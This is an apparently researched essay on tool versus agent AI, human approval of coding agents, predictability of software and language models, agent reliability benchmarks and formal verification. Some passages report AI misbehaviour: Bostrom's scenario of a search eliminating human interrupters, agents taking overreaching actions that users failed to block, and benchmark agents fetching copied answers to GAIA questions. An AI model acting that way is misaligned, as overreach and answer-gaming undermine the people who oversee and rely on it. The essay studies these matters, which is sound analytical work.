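*What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* replies that the example describes something close to an agent. A tool would choose its answer separately from how it presents the answer, so it wouldn't pick words for their effect on the patient. Karnofsky's pseudocode has this structure, because the report comes after all the scoring. But a reader of his 2012 objection noticed that the prediction function was ambiguous. It could predict what happens if people carry out an action, or what happens if the program outputs that action. In the second case, all the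 report's effects on its reader count towards the score, and the fatal cure is possible again. Karnofsky could specify the first, safer version in a written program, but developers of a trained system would have to find out which version their training had produced.

Even with a tool of the safer kind, people have to rely on its summary of a plan. Armstrong argued in *Tools versus agents* (2012) that a superintelligent plan would be a list of steps, such as funding a certain laboratory, emailing a politician and typing a series of commands, with no label such as "kill all humans" or "cure all diseases". Anyone who approved the plan would really be approving a description of it, so Armstrong thought the ability to summarise was "nearly the entirety of the problem". He granted that tools have one advantage over agents, because an agent could carry out a plan to kill people one at a time, but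 people following a tool's instructions would stop after a death or two, so proposing such a plan would achieve nothing. He took little comfort from this, because the remaining plans would be ones that people can't stop or don't want to stop.

Karnofsky answered Yudkowsky by describing a procedure and applying it to AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent, which no real computer could run. Programmers would have the machine compute the best policy, display it by a fixed method that wasn't maximising anything, and answer questions about its effects by another fixed method. The program would contain no code for carrying out the policy. The programmers would adjust the program and run it again if the policy looked destructive, or carry out the policy by other means if it looked good. They would consider more automation only after the program had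 proved reliable over many rounds.

Yudkowsky replied that any plan has too many effects to list, so a useful answer has to pick out the ones people care about. A program that didn't know people value music might offer to free up computer storage without mentioning that it would do so by overwriting everyone's music collection. Karnofsky's answer was the display in Google Maps, which works well for routes because drivers know what to ask about and soon notice a bad route. People have no such experience with an untried plan. Still, they can question a tool before acting on its plan, which they can't do with an agent that has already acted. The objections show that a tool AGI would be less safe than it sounds, but not that it would be as dangerous as an agent.

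### When searching involves acting

In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that software built as a tool could act before it reports anything. Programmers increasingly specify what counts as success and leave the software to search for a solution. A powerful search may need managing, so the software might first plan how to search, including what data to gather and how to use its computing power. Bostrom thought a sufficiently capable program might plan to begin by acquiring more computing resources and eliminating "potential interrupters (such as human beings)". If it carried out such a plan, it would be acting as an agent even though nobody had designed it as one. He concluded that if tools needed searches this powerful, it would be better to build an agent openly, because programmers could more easily see which criteria determined its output.

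Managing a search doesn't make a program dangerous by itself. Chess programs constantly decide which lines to examine further and how long to search before making a move. None of them has tried to acquire more hardware, because their only options are moves and how to use their time. Bostrom's scenario requires a search whose options include actions in the outside world, and software that can take those actions while it is still searching.

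Some AI systems now meet that description. A research assistant that browses websites and runs its own code acts many times before it produces a report, even if the report is its only output and a person reads all of it before doing anything. In Karnofsky's terms, the assistant takes an agent's actions during its first step, although its second step is a tool's.

### Two lists of software

Besides Google Maps, Karnofsky cited Google Search, Apple's assistant Siri, Watson and the chess program Rybka to support his prediction. He wrote that every application he knew of worked in essentially the same way.

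Yudkowsky told him to look for counterexamples. A computer doesn't ask permission to reallocate memory, and a car doesn't ask before it changes the fuel mix or applies stability control. Factory robots move without suggesting the movement to a worker, and high-frequency trading programs place orders within microseconds. He argued that people overestimate how much software consults them because they notice the software that does. Programmers include a person when the person's advice is worth the trouble of getting it, and usually it isn't.

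Karnofsky counted applications, while Yudkowsky counted lines of code. A route planner leaves the decision to its user, but it runs on an operating system that reallocates memory without the user's approval. Karnofsky's list shows that software can do difficult thinking and leave the action to a person, even when it is better at the task. It doesn't show that people will want to keep things that way. Search engines and chess programs produce information, which is what their users wanted.

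Yudkowsky's list refutes the idea that most software waits for approval. But Karnofsky also claimed that people let software act only once they are very confident that it is safe, and most of the list fits that claim. Engine controllers and factory robots choose from a narrow range of actions, which engineers test at length before anyone relies on these systems.

Trading programs fit the pattern of software waiting for human decisions less well. In the discussion of Karnofsky's objection, one commenter noted that high-frequency trading already accounted for over half of equity trading volume, though people advised by software still dominated slower trading. In high-frequency trading, a firm that waited for human approval would be too slow and lose the trade. On 1 August 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. Its managers presumably thought the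 software was safe enough, but competition gave them a strong reason to think so.

### The cost of waiting

Tallinn had made a similar point about AGI in May 2011. He expected rival groups to be under "enormous strategic pressure" to cut the time their systems spent waiting for people. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but didn't think it very relevant, because he expected whoever first switched on such a system to gain a decisive advantage.

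Gwern Branwen made a general argument from this pressure in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. If people account for a fraction h of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose software works for 90 minutes and a person then spends 10 minutes checking the result. If the software becomes ten times as fast, the job takes 19 minutes instead of 100, and more than half of that time is spent waiting for the person.

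Human decisions may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where each player has a computer, the human players used to add a lot by choosing among the moves that several programs suggested. Gwern reports that from around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiments to try. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional level by predicting the moves of human players, but it became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act and so be a tool. Gwern concedes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

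This second argument is more about how systems learn than how people use them afterwards. A program that learned Go by playing can still show its preferred move and let a person place the stone. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, links the two by arguing that training AIs to be more effective also tends to make them more driven, so engineers can't count on getting a docile tool. If that is right, leaving the final action to a person may not be enough to keep an AI docile. But the economic argument explains why people would choose to let AIs act for themselves. The researcher Eric Drexler instead expects narrow tools to win in the market, despite the benefits of agency.

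Gwern also doubts that Google Maps is a tool. Google can test changes on its users, and it benefits when they use the service more. Drivers follow the directions, often without thinking, and this changes the traffic that the program then measures. Gwern calls Google Maps a "secret agent" that acts through its drivers. This is a loose use of "agent", since each driver can still ignore the directions. But a person who always follows a tool's advice decides little, and the same problem has since appeared with software that asks for permission.

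### Approval in 2025 and 2026

The technical part of Tallinn's prediction came true easily. A language model by itself produces text. A programmer can turn it into an agent by writing a loop that runs the commands in the text, adds the results to the model's input and prompts the model again. The loop can be very short, and programmers were already connecting OpenAI's GPT-3 to a command line in 2020.

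Karnofsky expected caution to hold people back. In 2012 he wrote that anyone who launched an AGI as an agent to gain power would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed". But he allowed for gradual change, in which people dropped particular steps of human review once those steps clearly worked as intended.

Coding agents are a good test because so many people use them. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spent an average of 20 hours a week with it in 2026. By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before it wrote any file or ran any command, though users could turn this off. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls that default "purposefully conservative".

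Many users let the agent work without approving each step. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people supervise the agent, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. According to jc-aiwiki's summary, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for newer users. They had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

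This looks a lot like the gradual change that Karnofsky allowed for. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces the conclusion of Anthropic's study that people gave models less freedom than the models could handle. But some users turned off Claude Code's permission checks without waiting to be very confident, even though the option that does this has the word "dangerously" in its name.

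In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for its agent Claude Code on most individual and team plans. The agent no longer asks the user about every command, and a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look harmful. The software developer Willison (2026) reports that he asked Anthropic employees how they ran Claude Code safely, and they told him almost everyone at the company used auto mode.

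Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code mainly because people had stopped reading the permission prompts. Users approved 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The company also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were each asked to approve a dangerous command in the middle of a coding session. According to Hyrax, the testers caught the command 13.6% of the time and the classifier caught it 89% of the time. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

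Anthropic benefits when its agent runs for longer, and paid testers may be less careful than people working on their own files. But there is similar evidence from elsewhere. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, including actions that went beyond what it should have done. Those who approved actions one at a time allowed 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40.3%. In the initial sample of 94 people, rules that participants wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving actions one at a time.

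Speed was the other reason for the change. Anthropic found that teams using auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to code). Vorwerck (2026) writes in *Running auto mode in production* that human oversight "becomes the bottleneck" when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Tallinn, and later Gwern, made the same economic argument, and a developer now gives it as a reason for changing its product.

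So Karnofsky's expectation was only partly right. Anthropic tested auto mode before making it the default, and it kept a safeguard. But it argued that the classifier did better than inattentive people, which is a much lower standard than being very sure the agent is safe. In Anthropic's own experiment, the classifier missed about one dangerous command in nine.

Anyone can check whether a coding agent asked for approval before it acted, and the same would be true of an AGI. Where coding agents no longer wait for approval, it is because people chose to let them act without it, and people could reverse that by changing a setting. It would be harder to get people to use the judgement that approval was supposed to involve. They may judge better when asked fewer, larger questions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, compared with about 3% of single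 actions. But programmers can evaluate a plan for a piece of software, and they might not be able to evaluate an AGI's plans.

Many present systems still work as tools. A text-only chatbot or a phone's route planner gives advice and leaves the user to act on it. Agents can act themselves, but they still commonly ask for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counted 15 production systems that can pause for a person's approval. Some ask only when an action would leave a sandbox, and others ask once about a whole plan. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a comparison of five commercial agents which found that users often had to choose between burdensome manual approval and leaving the decisions to a language model.

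*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a compromise in a system that helps scientists run large computing jobs. By default, its agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They have to ask before submitting any job or writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, partly because such a write could change the agent's own permissions. These questions are rarer than a coding agent's constant prompts, and a wrong answer could have worse consequences, so waiting for a person is more likely to be worthwhile.

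## Predictability

Asking a person to approve an action does little good unless the person can tell roughly what will come of it. People tend to think of software as predictable in this way, but the word covers four properties, and a program can have one without the others:

- Repeatability, or determinism: the same input gives the same output.
- Foreseeable outputs: a person can work out a particular output before the program produces it.
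- Foreseeable results: a person can tell how things will turn out, such as who will win a game, without knowing the steps.
- Foreseeable abilities: the builders can tell what a system will be able to do before they have built it.

A casino can predict that it will make money over the year, even though it can't repeat a spin of the roulette wheel or predict where the ball will land. A hash function, which websites use to scramble passwords, always turns the same password into the same string, but nobody can predict the string without doing the calculation.

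### Short programs that surprise their readers

The outputs of ordinary software have never been predictable in general. For example, one program starts with a whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. Starting from 26, it stops after 10 steps. Starting from 27, it reaches 9,232 and takes 111 steps to stop. The program can be read in a few seconds, but the obvious way to find its path from 27 is to work through the steps.

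In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing showed that part of this difficulty is permanent. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. No program can do this for all cases, and the argument is short:

1. Suppose somebody has written a checker, H, that always gives the right answer.
2. Write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P would stop if given its own text as input. If H answers that P would stop, D runs forever. If H answers that P would run forever, D stops.
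3. Now give D its own text. Whatever H answers about D, D does the opposite, so H is wrong about D and can't exist.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the undecidability of the halting problem to every question about what programs compute, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Suppose a checker could tell whether any program ever outputs the number 7. To find out whether a program P stops, one could write a new program that runs P, discards its output, and then outputs 7. The new program outputs 7 exactly when P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works for other properties, with a small adjustment for those that a program with no output already has.

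Real computers have limited memory, so a checker could follow a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. But a memory of only 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so this is no help in practice.

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram, in *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (2026), argues that even tiny programs often behave unexpectedly. He examined Turing machines, which are minimal computers with a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes them, and a short table of rules. One machine with six rules seems to add 1 to whatever number is on its tape, but it returns 9 when given 7. Another works for every input from 0 to 14 but returns 20 for 15. A machine with eight rules works up to 62 but returns 72 for 63.

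Wolfram's explanation is computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if no shortcut gives its outcome with much less work than running it. He thinks nearly all systems whose behaviour isn't obviously simple are irreducible. This is a conjecture, and the faulty adding machines support it less than they seem to. The one that fails at 7 also fails at 15, 23 and every other number whose binary form ends in 111, and Wolfram gives a formula for the size of the error, so its outputs are entirely predictable once somebody has studied it. A better example is a short expression in two symbols that he kept rewriting by fixed rules. It showed no sign of stopping after 100,000 steps, but stopped after 137,356,329.

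Wolfram also argues that a program whose behaviour people could completely foresee would not be worth running. This is right about a program's exact output, but people can still know in advance that the output will have the properties they need. Someone who sorts 10,000 names knows that the list will come out in alphabetical order, and runs the program to find out who is 500th. Wolfram proves that certain Turing machines add 1 correctly for every possible input. He also accepts that irreducible systems always contain "pockets" of behaviour that people can predict, and much of software engineering consists of keeping the behaviour that matters inside such a pocket.

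He is less hopeful about neural networks, which he compares to trained wild animals. Training assembles pieces of computation that seem to meet the objective, but they almost certainly don't form a mechanism people can understand. A network can therefore always produce something unexpected.

### Whether anyone could compute that an AI is safe

The computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues apply the halting problem to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They imagine a superintelligent machine that can run any program, and a containment procedure that must decide whether a given program would harm people. They then describe a program that runs another program, P, and does something harmful if and only if P stops. A procedure that could always recognise harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. They also use Rice's theorem to argue that there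 can be no general test for whether a machine is superintelligent.

The proof is sound, but it shows only that no procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether that program is harmless. It would apply equally to an ordinary laptop, which can also run any program. Airlines can still use autopilots because engineers only have to establish that the autopilot is harmless, and they can write it to make this easy to check.

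A checker can also avoid the theorem's limit by sometimes giving no answer. Many programming languages come with type checkers, which reject any program they can't show to be free of certain errors. They also reject some harmless programs, which programmers then rewrite until they pass. A containment procedure could likewise let through only what it could show to be safe, but it would also block some things that were safe and useful.

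The main disagreement is over how much it would take to make an AGI predictable, and computability theory doesn't settle it. An AGI would probably write and run its own programs, so its operators would constantly face new code. They could require it to write code that is easy to check. The weights of a trained system are harder to check, because nobody designed them to be analysable.

### Foreseeing the win but not the moves

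The designers of Deep Blue could not have beaten Kasparov at chess. If they could have predicted each of its moves, they could have played those moves themselves and won. So they could not predict its moves, at least not at the speed of a game. But they had good reason to expect it to do well, because they had built it to look for winning positions and had seen how strongly it played.

Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for uncertainty about what a more intelligent agent will do. He named it after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who found that he couldn't write convincingly about characters much cleverer than himself. It differs from ordinary ignorance because an observer who can't predict a strong chess engine's moves can still be fairly sure that it will win. The observer also can't predict the moves of a player who picks them at random, but expects that player to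 lose.

Karnofsky asks which properties become incoherent, and predictability can be one of them. Suppose people refused to trust an AGI unless an unaided person could foresee its every decision. Where the AGI decides better than the person, this demand is incoherent, because anyone who could foresee the better decisions could make them. A system that met the demand could decide faster than the person, but no better.

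People can sometimes predict the behaviour of a system that outperforms them. If a chess engine is better than a strong player only because it is faster, the player may be able to work out in a month the move that the engine chooses in a second. A second computer running a copy of the engine can predict every move, though somebody then has to judge the prediction. People can also foresee limits on a system's behaviour without foreseeing its choices. For example, they can know that a chess engine's next move will be legal without knowing which move it will be, because the program considers only legal moves.

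Predicting the result also depends on knowing the system's goal. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the code, and the rules of chess define a win. Observers of a very capable trained system might be confident that it would achieve its goal without knowing what the goal was. Its competence would then make the outcome harder to predict in the ways people care about, because fewer accidents and obstacles would stop it.

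### Why the same question gets different answers

Repeatability, which means getting the same output from the same input, is a weaker property than predictability. Language models in normal use lack it, partly by design. A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and the software then picks among the high-scoring ones partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At temperature 0 the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the same question should get the same answer, but in practice the answers often differ.

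The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives the same result. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real machines keep more digits, but the order still matters. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) gives a list of eight numbers that can add up to 102 different totals, depending on the order.

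That explains how answers could differ, but not why the order would change from one run to the next. He showed that the routines a language model uses to produce text give identical results when a graphics chip repeats exactly the same work. This mostly ruled out the explanation many engineers had given, that the order depended on which of the chip's thousands of simultaneous calculations finished first.

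The computation for the same request can vary because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The order in which it adds numbers depends on the batch size, so a user's answer depends on how busy the server is. The process is deterministic only if the input includes the other requests in the batch as well as the user's own.

Horace He asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City", presumably because the two continuations had nearly equal scores. He then rewrote the routines that run the model so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model,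 a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the rewritten routines.

Fixing the starting point of the random number generator is not enough to make a language model give the same answer every time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this controls only the deliberate randomness. Preventing differences in arithmetic also requires repeatable routines and a server on which the way requests are batched doesn't affect the results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that changing the number or version of the chips can alter answers too. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, because they write out long chains of working before they answer, and a tiny difference early on can change the rest of the chain.

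Two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes intended to make their results repeatable. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested these modes by varying the batch, the way the server split up a prompt, and whether it reused earlier calculations. With one Llama model, three of the four repeatable set-ups gave identical scores every time. With a Gemma model, all four showed differences in every kind of test. Qin and colleagues then built a server with a mathematical proof that such variations can't affect the scores, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Their server is slower than the normal modes of both programs.

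Cost is probably the main reason few companies use such modes for their customers. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test with eleven simultaneous requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. Making that one answer repeatable cut the whole system's output by 56%.

Engineers know how to restore the repeatability that trained systems have lost, and nothing about AGI seems to change that. But repeatability is less useful than people may hope. Qin and colleagues point out that a server can meet their definition and give wrong answers every time. Repeatability lets an operator replay an incident to find out what happened, but not predict how the system would answer a slightly different question. And an agent that browses the web or deals with customers hardly ever gets exactly the same input twice.

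### Agents that succeed only some of the time

For agents, it is more useful to ask whether they succeed at the same tasks each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests this on two sets of tasks, using 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that date from early 2024 to mid-2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The paper uses only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors.

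Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, made 20% of tool calls fail, and changed the format of the data. They calculated twelve measures from these runs.

| Dimension | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
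| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, when data formats change, and when somebody rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether its successes get higher confidence than its failures, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent keeps to its rules, and how serious the breaches are |

The formula for how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its attempts that succeed. This equals 1 minus the ratio of the outcome's variance, p(1 − p), to the largest value that variance can take, 0.25. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

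A success rate of 90% scores only (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. Two independent attempts will both succeed 81% of the time and both fail 1% of the time, so their outcomes will differ 18% of the time. With five attempts per task, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04.

In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the accuracy of 15 agents, averaged over two sets of tasks, ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. Their scores for consistent outcomes range from 0.55 to 0.87. With five attempts per task, these scores mean that two attempts at the same task have different outcomes about 28% of the time for the least consistent agent and about 8% for the most consistent. Overall reliability, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

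Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in ability brought only small gains in reliability. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order. Most coped well with broken tools, but several did noticeably worse when someone merely reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a problem. Recent models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

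The contrast between ability and reliability partly results from how they are measured. An agent that goes from succeeding at a task 10% of the time to succeeding half the time has become more useful, but its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0. Anthropic's old Claude 3 Haiku succeeded in 20.5% of its attempts on τ-bench and still scored 0.761, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, mostly because it failed consistently. Robustness was already between 0.84 and 0.99 for every agent, so a third of the overall score had little room to rise. The formula is right to treat steady failure as predictable, since it measures how well people can foresee what an agent will do, but a slowly rising score doesn't necessarily mean that agents are improving slowly.

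Accuracy also improved more than reliability in the study's newer models. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on τ-bench rose from 60.3% to 79.5%, while the consistency of outcomes rose from 0.795 to 0.829. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy on GAIA rose from 52.5% to 76.2%, while overall reliability rose from 0.78 to 0.82, according to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker doesn't cover the stronger models these companies have since released, so the trend may have changed.

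Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that a capable enough system would be reliable anyway. They agree that an agent that always succeeded would be perfectly consistent, but reply that no current agent comes close and that developers keep moving on to harder tasks. They also acknowledge that they used only two sets of tasks, set up the agents in only one way for each, and relied on a language model to judge safety.

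Their measures of confidence come closest to testing whether people can foresee results. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. Newer models' average confidence is closer to their average success rate, so users can foresee roughly how many tasks will fail. It is harder to tell which tasks those will be. For a randomly chosen success and failure, the agent had reported higher confidence in the success between 54% and 75% of the time, depending on the model, while guessing would give 50%. On GAIA this has hardly improved, and in some of the latest models it has got worse.

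Reliability testing gives much weaker foresight than Deep Blue's designers had, and its results may stop applying. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence of reliability holds only for the exact system tested. Owners may have to test again when they change the model, the prompt or the tools. A system that alters itself as it learns could make earlier evidence obsolete without anyone deciding to change the system.

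### Foreseeing abilities before they exist

Programmers usually know what a written program will be able to do, because they put the features in. One exception is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. In it, a few simple rules switch the cells of a grid on or off. Conway suspected that no pattern could grow forever, and offered 50 dollars to anyone who could settle the question. Within weeks, a group led by the programmer Bill Gosper had found a pattern that does. Others later showed that patterns in the game can carry out any computation.

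Developers can accurately forecast a language model's error in predicting text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that this error falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, by about 11% for each tenfold increase. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final error before training finished, using smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

People care about a model's abilities, which can improve less smoothly than its error in predicting text. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it completes the task 12% of the time, at 95% it does so 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. If we measure only completed tasks, the ability seems to appear suddenly, even though accuracy per step improved steadily. *Are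 Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argues that many apparent jumps result from this choice of measure. If so, forecasters can predict such jumps, provided they know which steps to measure.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, found a fairly regular trend in the length of tasks that AI models can complete. METR measured the length of tasks, mostly in software, by how long they took skilled people, then worked out the length at which a model fails half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster from 2024. Forecasts depend heavily on the rate. Over 21 months, doubling every seven months multiplies the length by 8, while doubling every four months multiplies it by 38. METR also found that the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time are only about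 a fifth as long as those it can complete half the time.

All these forecasts concern tests already chosen. People have discovered other abilities only after a model's release. In 2022 Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to one set of arithmetic problems raised an existing OpenAI model's score from 17.7% to 78.7%. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) reports that Google's video generator Veo 3 could also trace the outlines of objects and solve simple mazes, though its developers had not explicitly trained it for either.

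The Princeton researchers had a less welcome surprise when they checked how their agents had answered GAIA's questions. In many cases, an agent had gone straight to a website that held a copy of the answers. The researchers knew the agents could search the web, which the tasks required, but had not foreseen that they would use it this way. They blocked the sites only after looking through the records.

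Forecasters can extrapolate a trend for each ability they think to measure, and more computing power or better theory may make those forecasts more accurate. But nobody can list an AGI's tasks in advance, so the forecasts would never cover all of its abilities.

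## Meeting a specification

A perfectly predictable program can still be wrong. People can judge its behaviour against its code, its specification, or what they wanted it to do. Nearly every program follows its code, since only a hardware fault or a bad translation into machine language can prevent this. Engineers usually call a program correct if it meets its specification, but users care whether it does what they wanted.

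### Three standards and one rocket

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the trouble began in the units that measure the rocket's movements and report them to its main computer. Engineers had kept nearly all of the units' software from Ariane 4. One part of it aligned the instruments before launch and went on running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, which on Ariane 4 made it possible to restart an interrupted countdown quickly. It had no purpose on Ariane 5. The failure then went as follows:

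1. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4.
2. The alignment software tried to convert a number related to that velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The number was too large, and this caused an error.
3. The backup unit shut down. The active unit, which ran the same software, shut down about 0.05 seconds later.
4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. It swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened, and the rocket broke apart.

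The computers followed their code exactly. They also met the specification by shutting down, since it required a unit's processor to stop after any such error. The people who wrote that rule were thinking of random hardware faults, where a healthy backup can take over.

But the code also contained a limit on horizontal velocity that the specification didn't mention. Programmers had found seven conversions that might fail and protected four of them. They left the others unprotected to save computing time, reasoning that the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin, but they were wrong about horizontal velocity. The specification also differed from what people wanted. They wanted a guidance unit that worked on Ariane 5's trajectory, not only the previous rocket's, but the project's partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the specification.

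Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, disputes the Board's verdict that the software's specification and design were at fault. He blames how engineers gathered the requirements for the whole rocket and designed its on-board computing. On either account, a proof that the software met its written specification might not have saved the rocket. A proof that no conversion could fail would have been more useful, because somebody would have had to write down the highest expected velocity and might have noticed that the figure came from the wrong rocket.

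### What proofs have covered

Most software has never had a complete specification, let alone a proof that it meets one. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) reports considerable disagreement about whether formal verification is practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects. But formal verification has produced good results where people have used it.

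The best-known case is seL4, an operating system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. In 2009 its developers proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as its specification requires. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the proof, later extended it to the machine code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler that translates the C. The group also proved that the specification implies strong security properties. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* explains that the proof rules out whole classes of common errors.

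All of this depends on assumptions. seL4's developers say the proofs assume, among other things, that the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written assembly code are correct. The proof that secrets don't leak also assumes that the hardware model includes every route by which information can travel. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges that this is false, since a program can, for example, give information away through the timing of its actions. The theorem is still true, but it covers only the routes in the model.

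CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the original program. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it and ordinary compilers by generating random programs, compiling each one with several compilers and comparing the results. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. One version of the widely used GCC treated 1 as greater than 255. CompCert's wrong-code bugs were in parts that the proof didn't cover. Its developers had proved the correctness of its middle end, the stage that optimises a program, and *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes Yang and colleagues as saying that "the middle-end bugs we found in all other compilers are absent".

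*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found in a study of three verified systems in which several computers keep copies of the same data.

| Where the fault lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | It didn't guarantee that the system would carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could pass an incorrect program |
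| Unproved code linking the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that one read would always fetch a client's whole request |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

The researchers spent more than eight months searching and looked specifically for faults in the protocols, so finding none is evidence that the proofs worked. Unverified systems of this kind, even mature ones, have many such faults. The three systems were research prototypes, and 16 bugs is a small sample, but the pattern matches CompCert's. In both cases, proof removed the errors it covered, and the remaining ones were in the specification, the tools and the assumptions about everything outside the verified code.

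The main obstacle to using proofs more widely has been the labor they require. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, but AI is now quickly reducing the work involved. In 2025 Bursuc and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in a verification system for Rust, and 27% in the proof language Lean. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Most of these programs were far smaller than a kernel like seL4.

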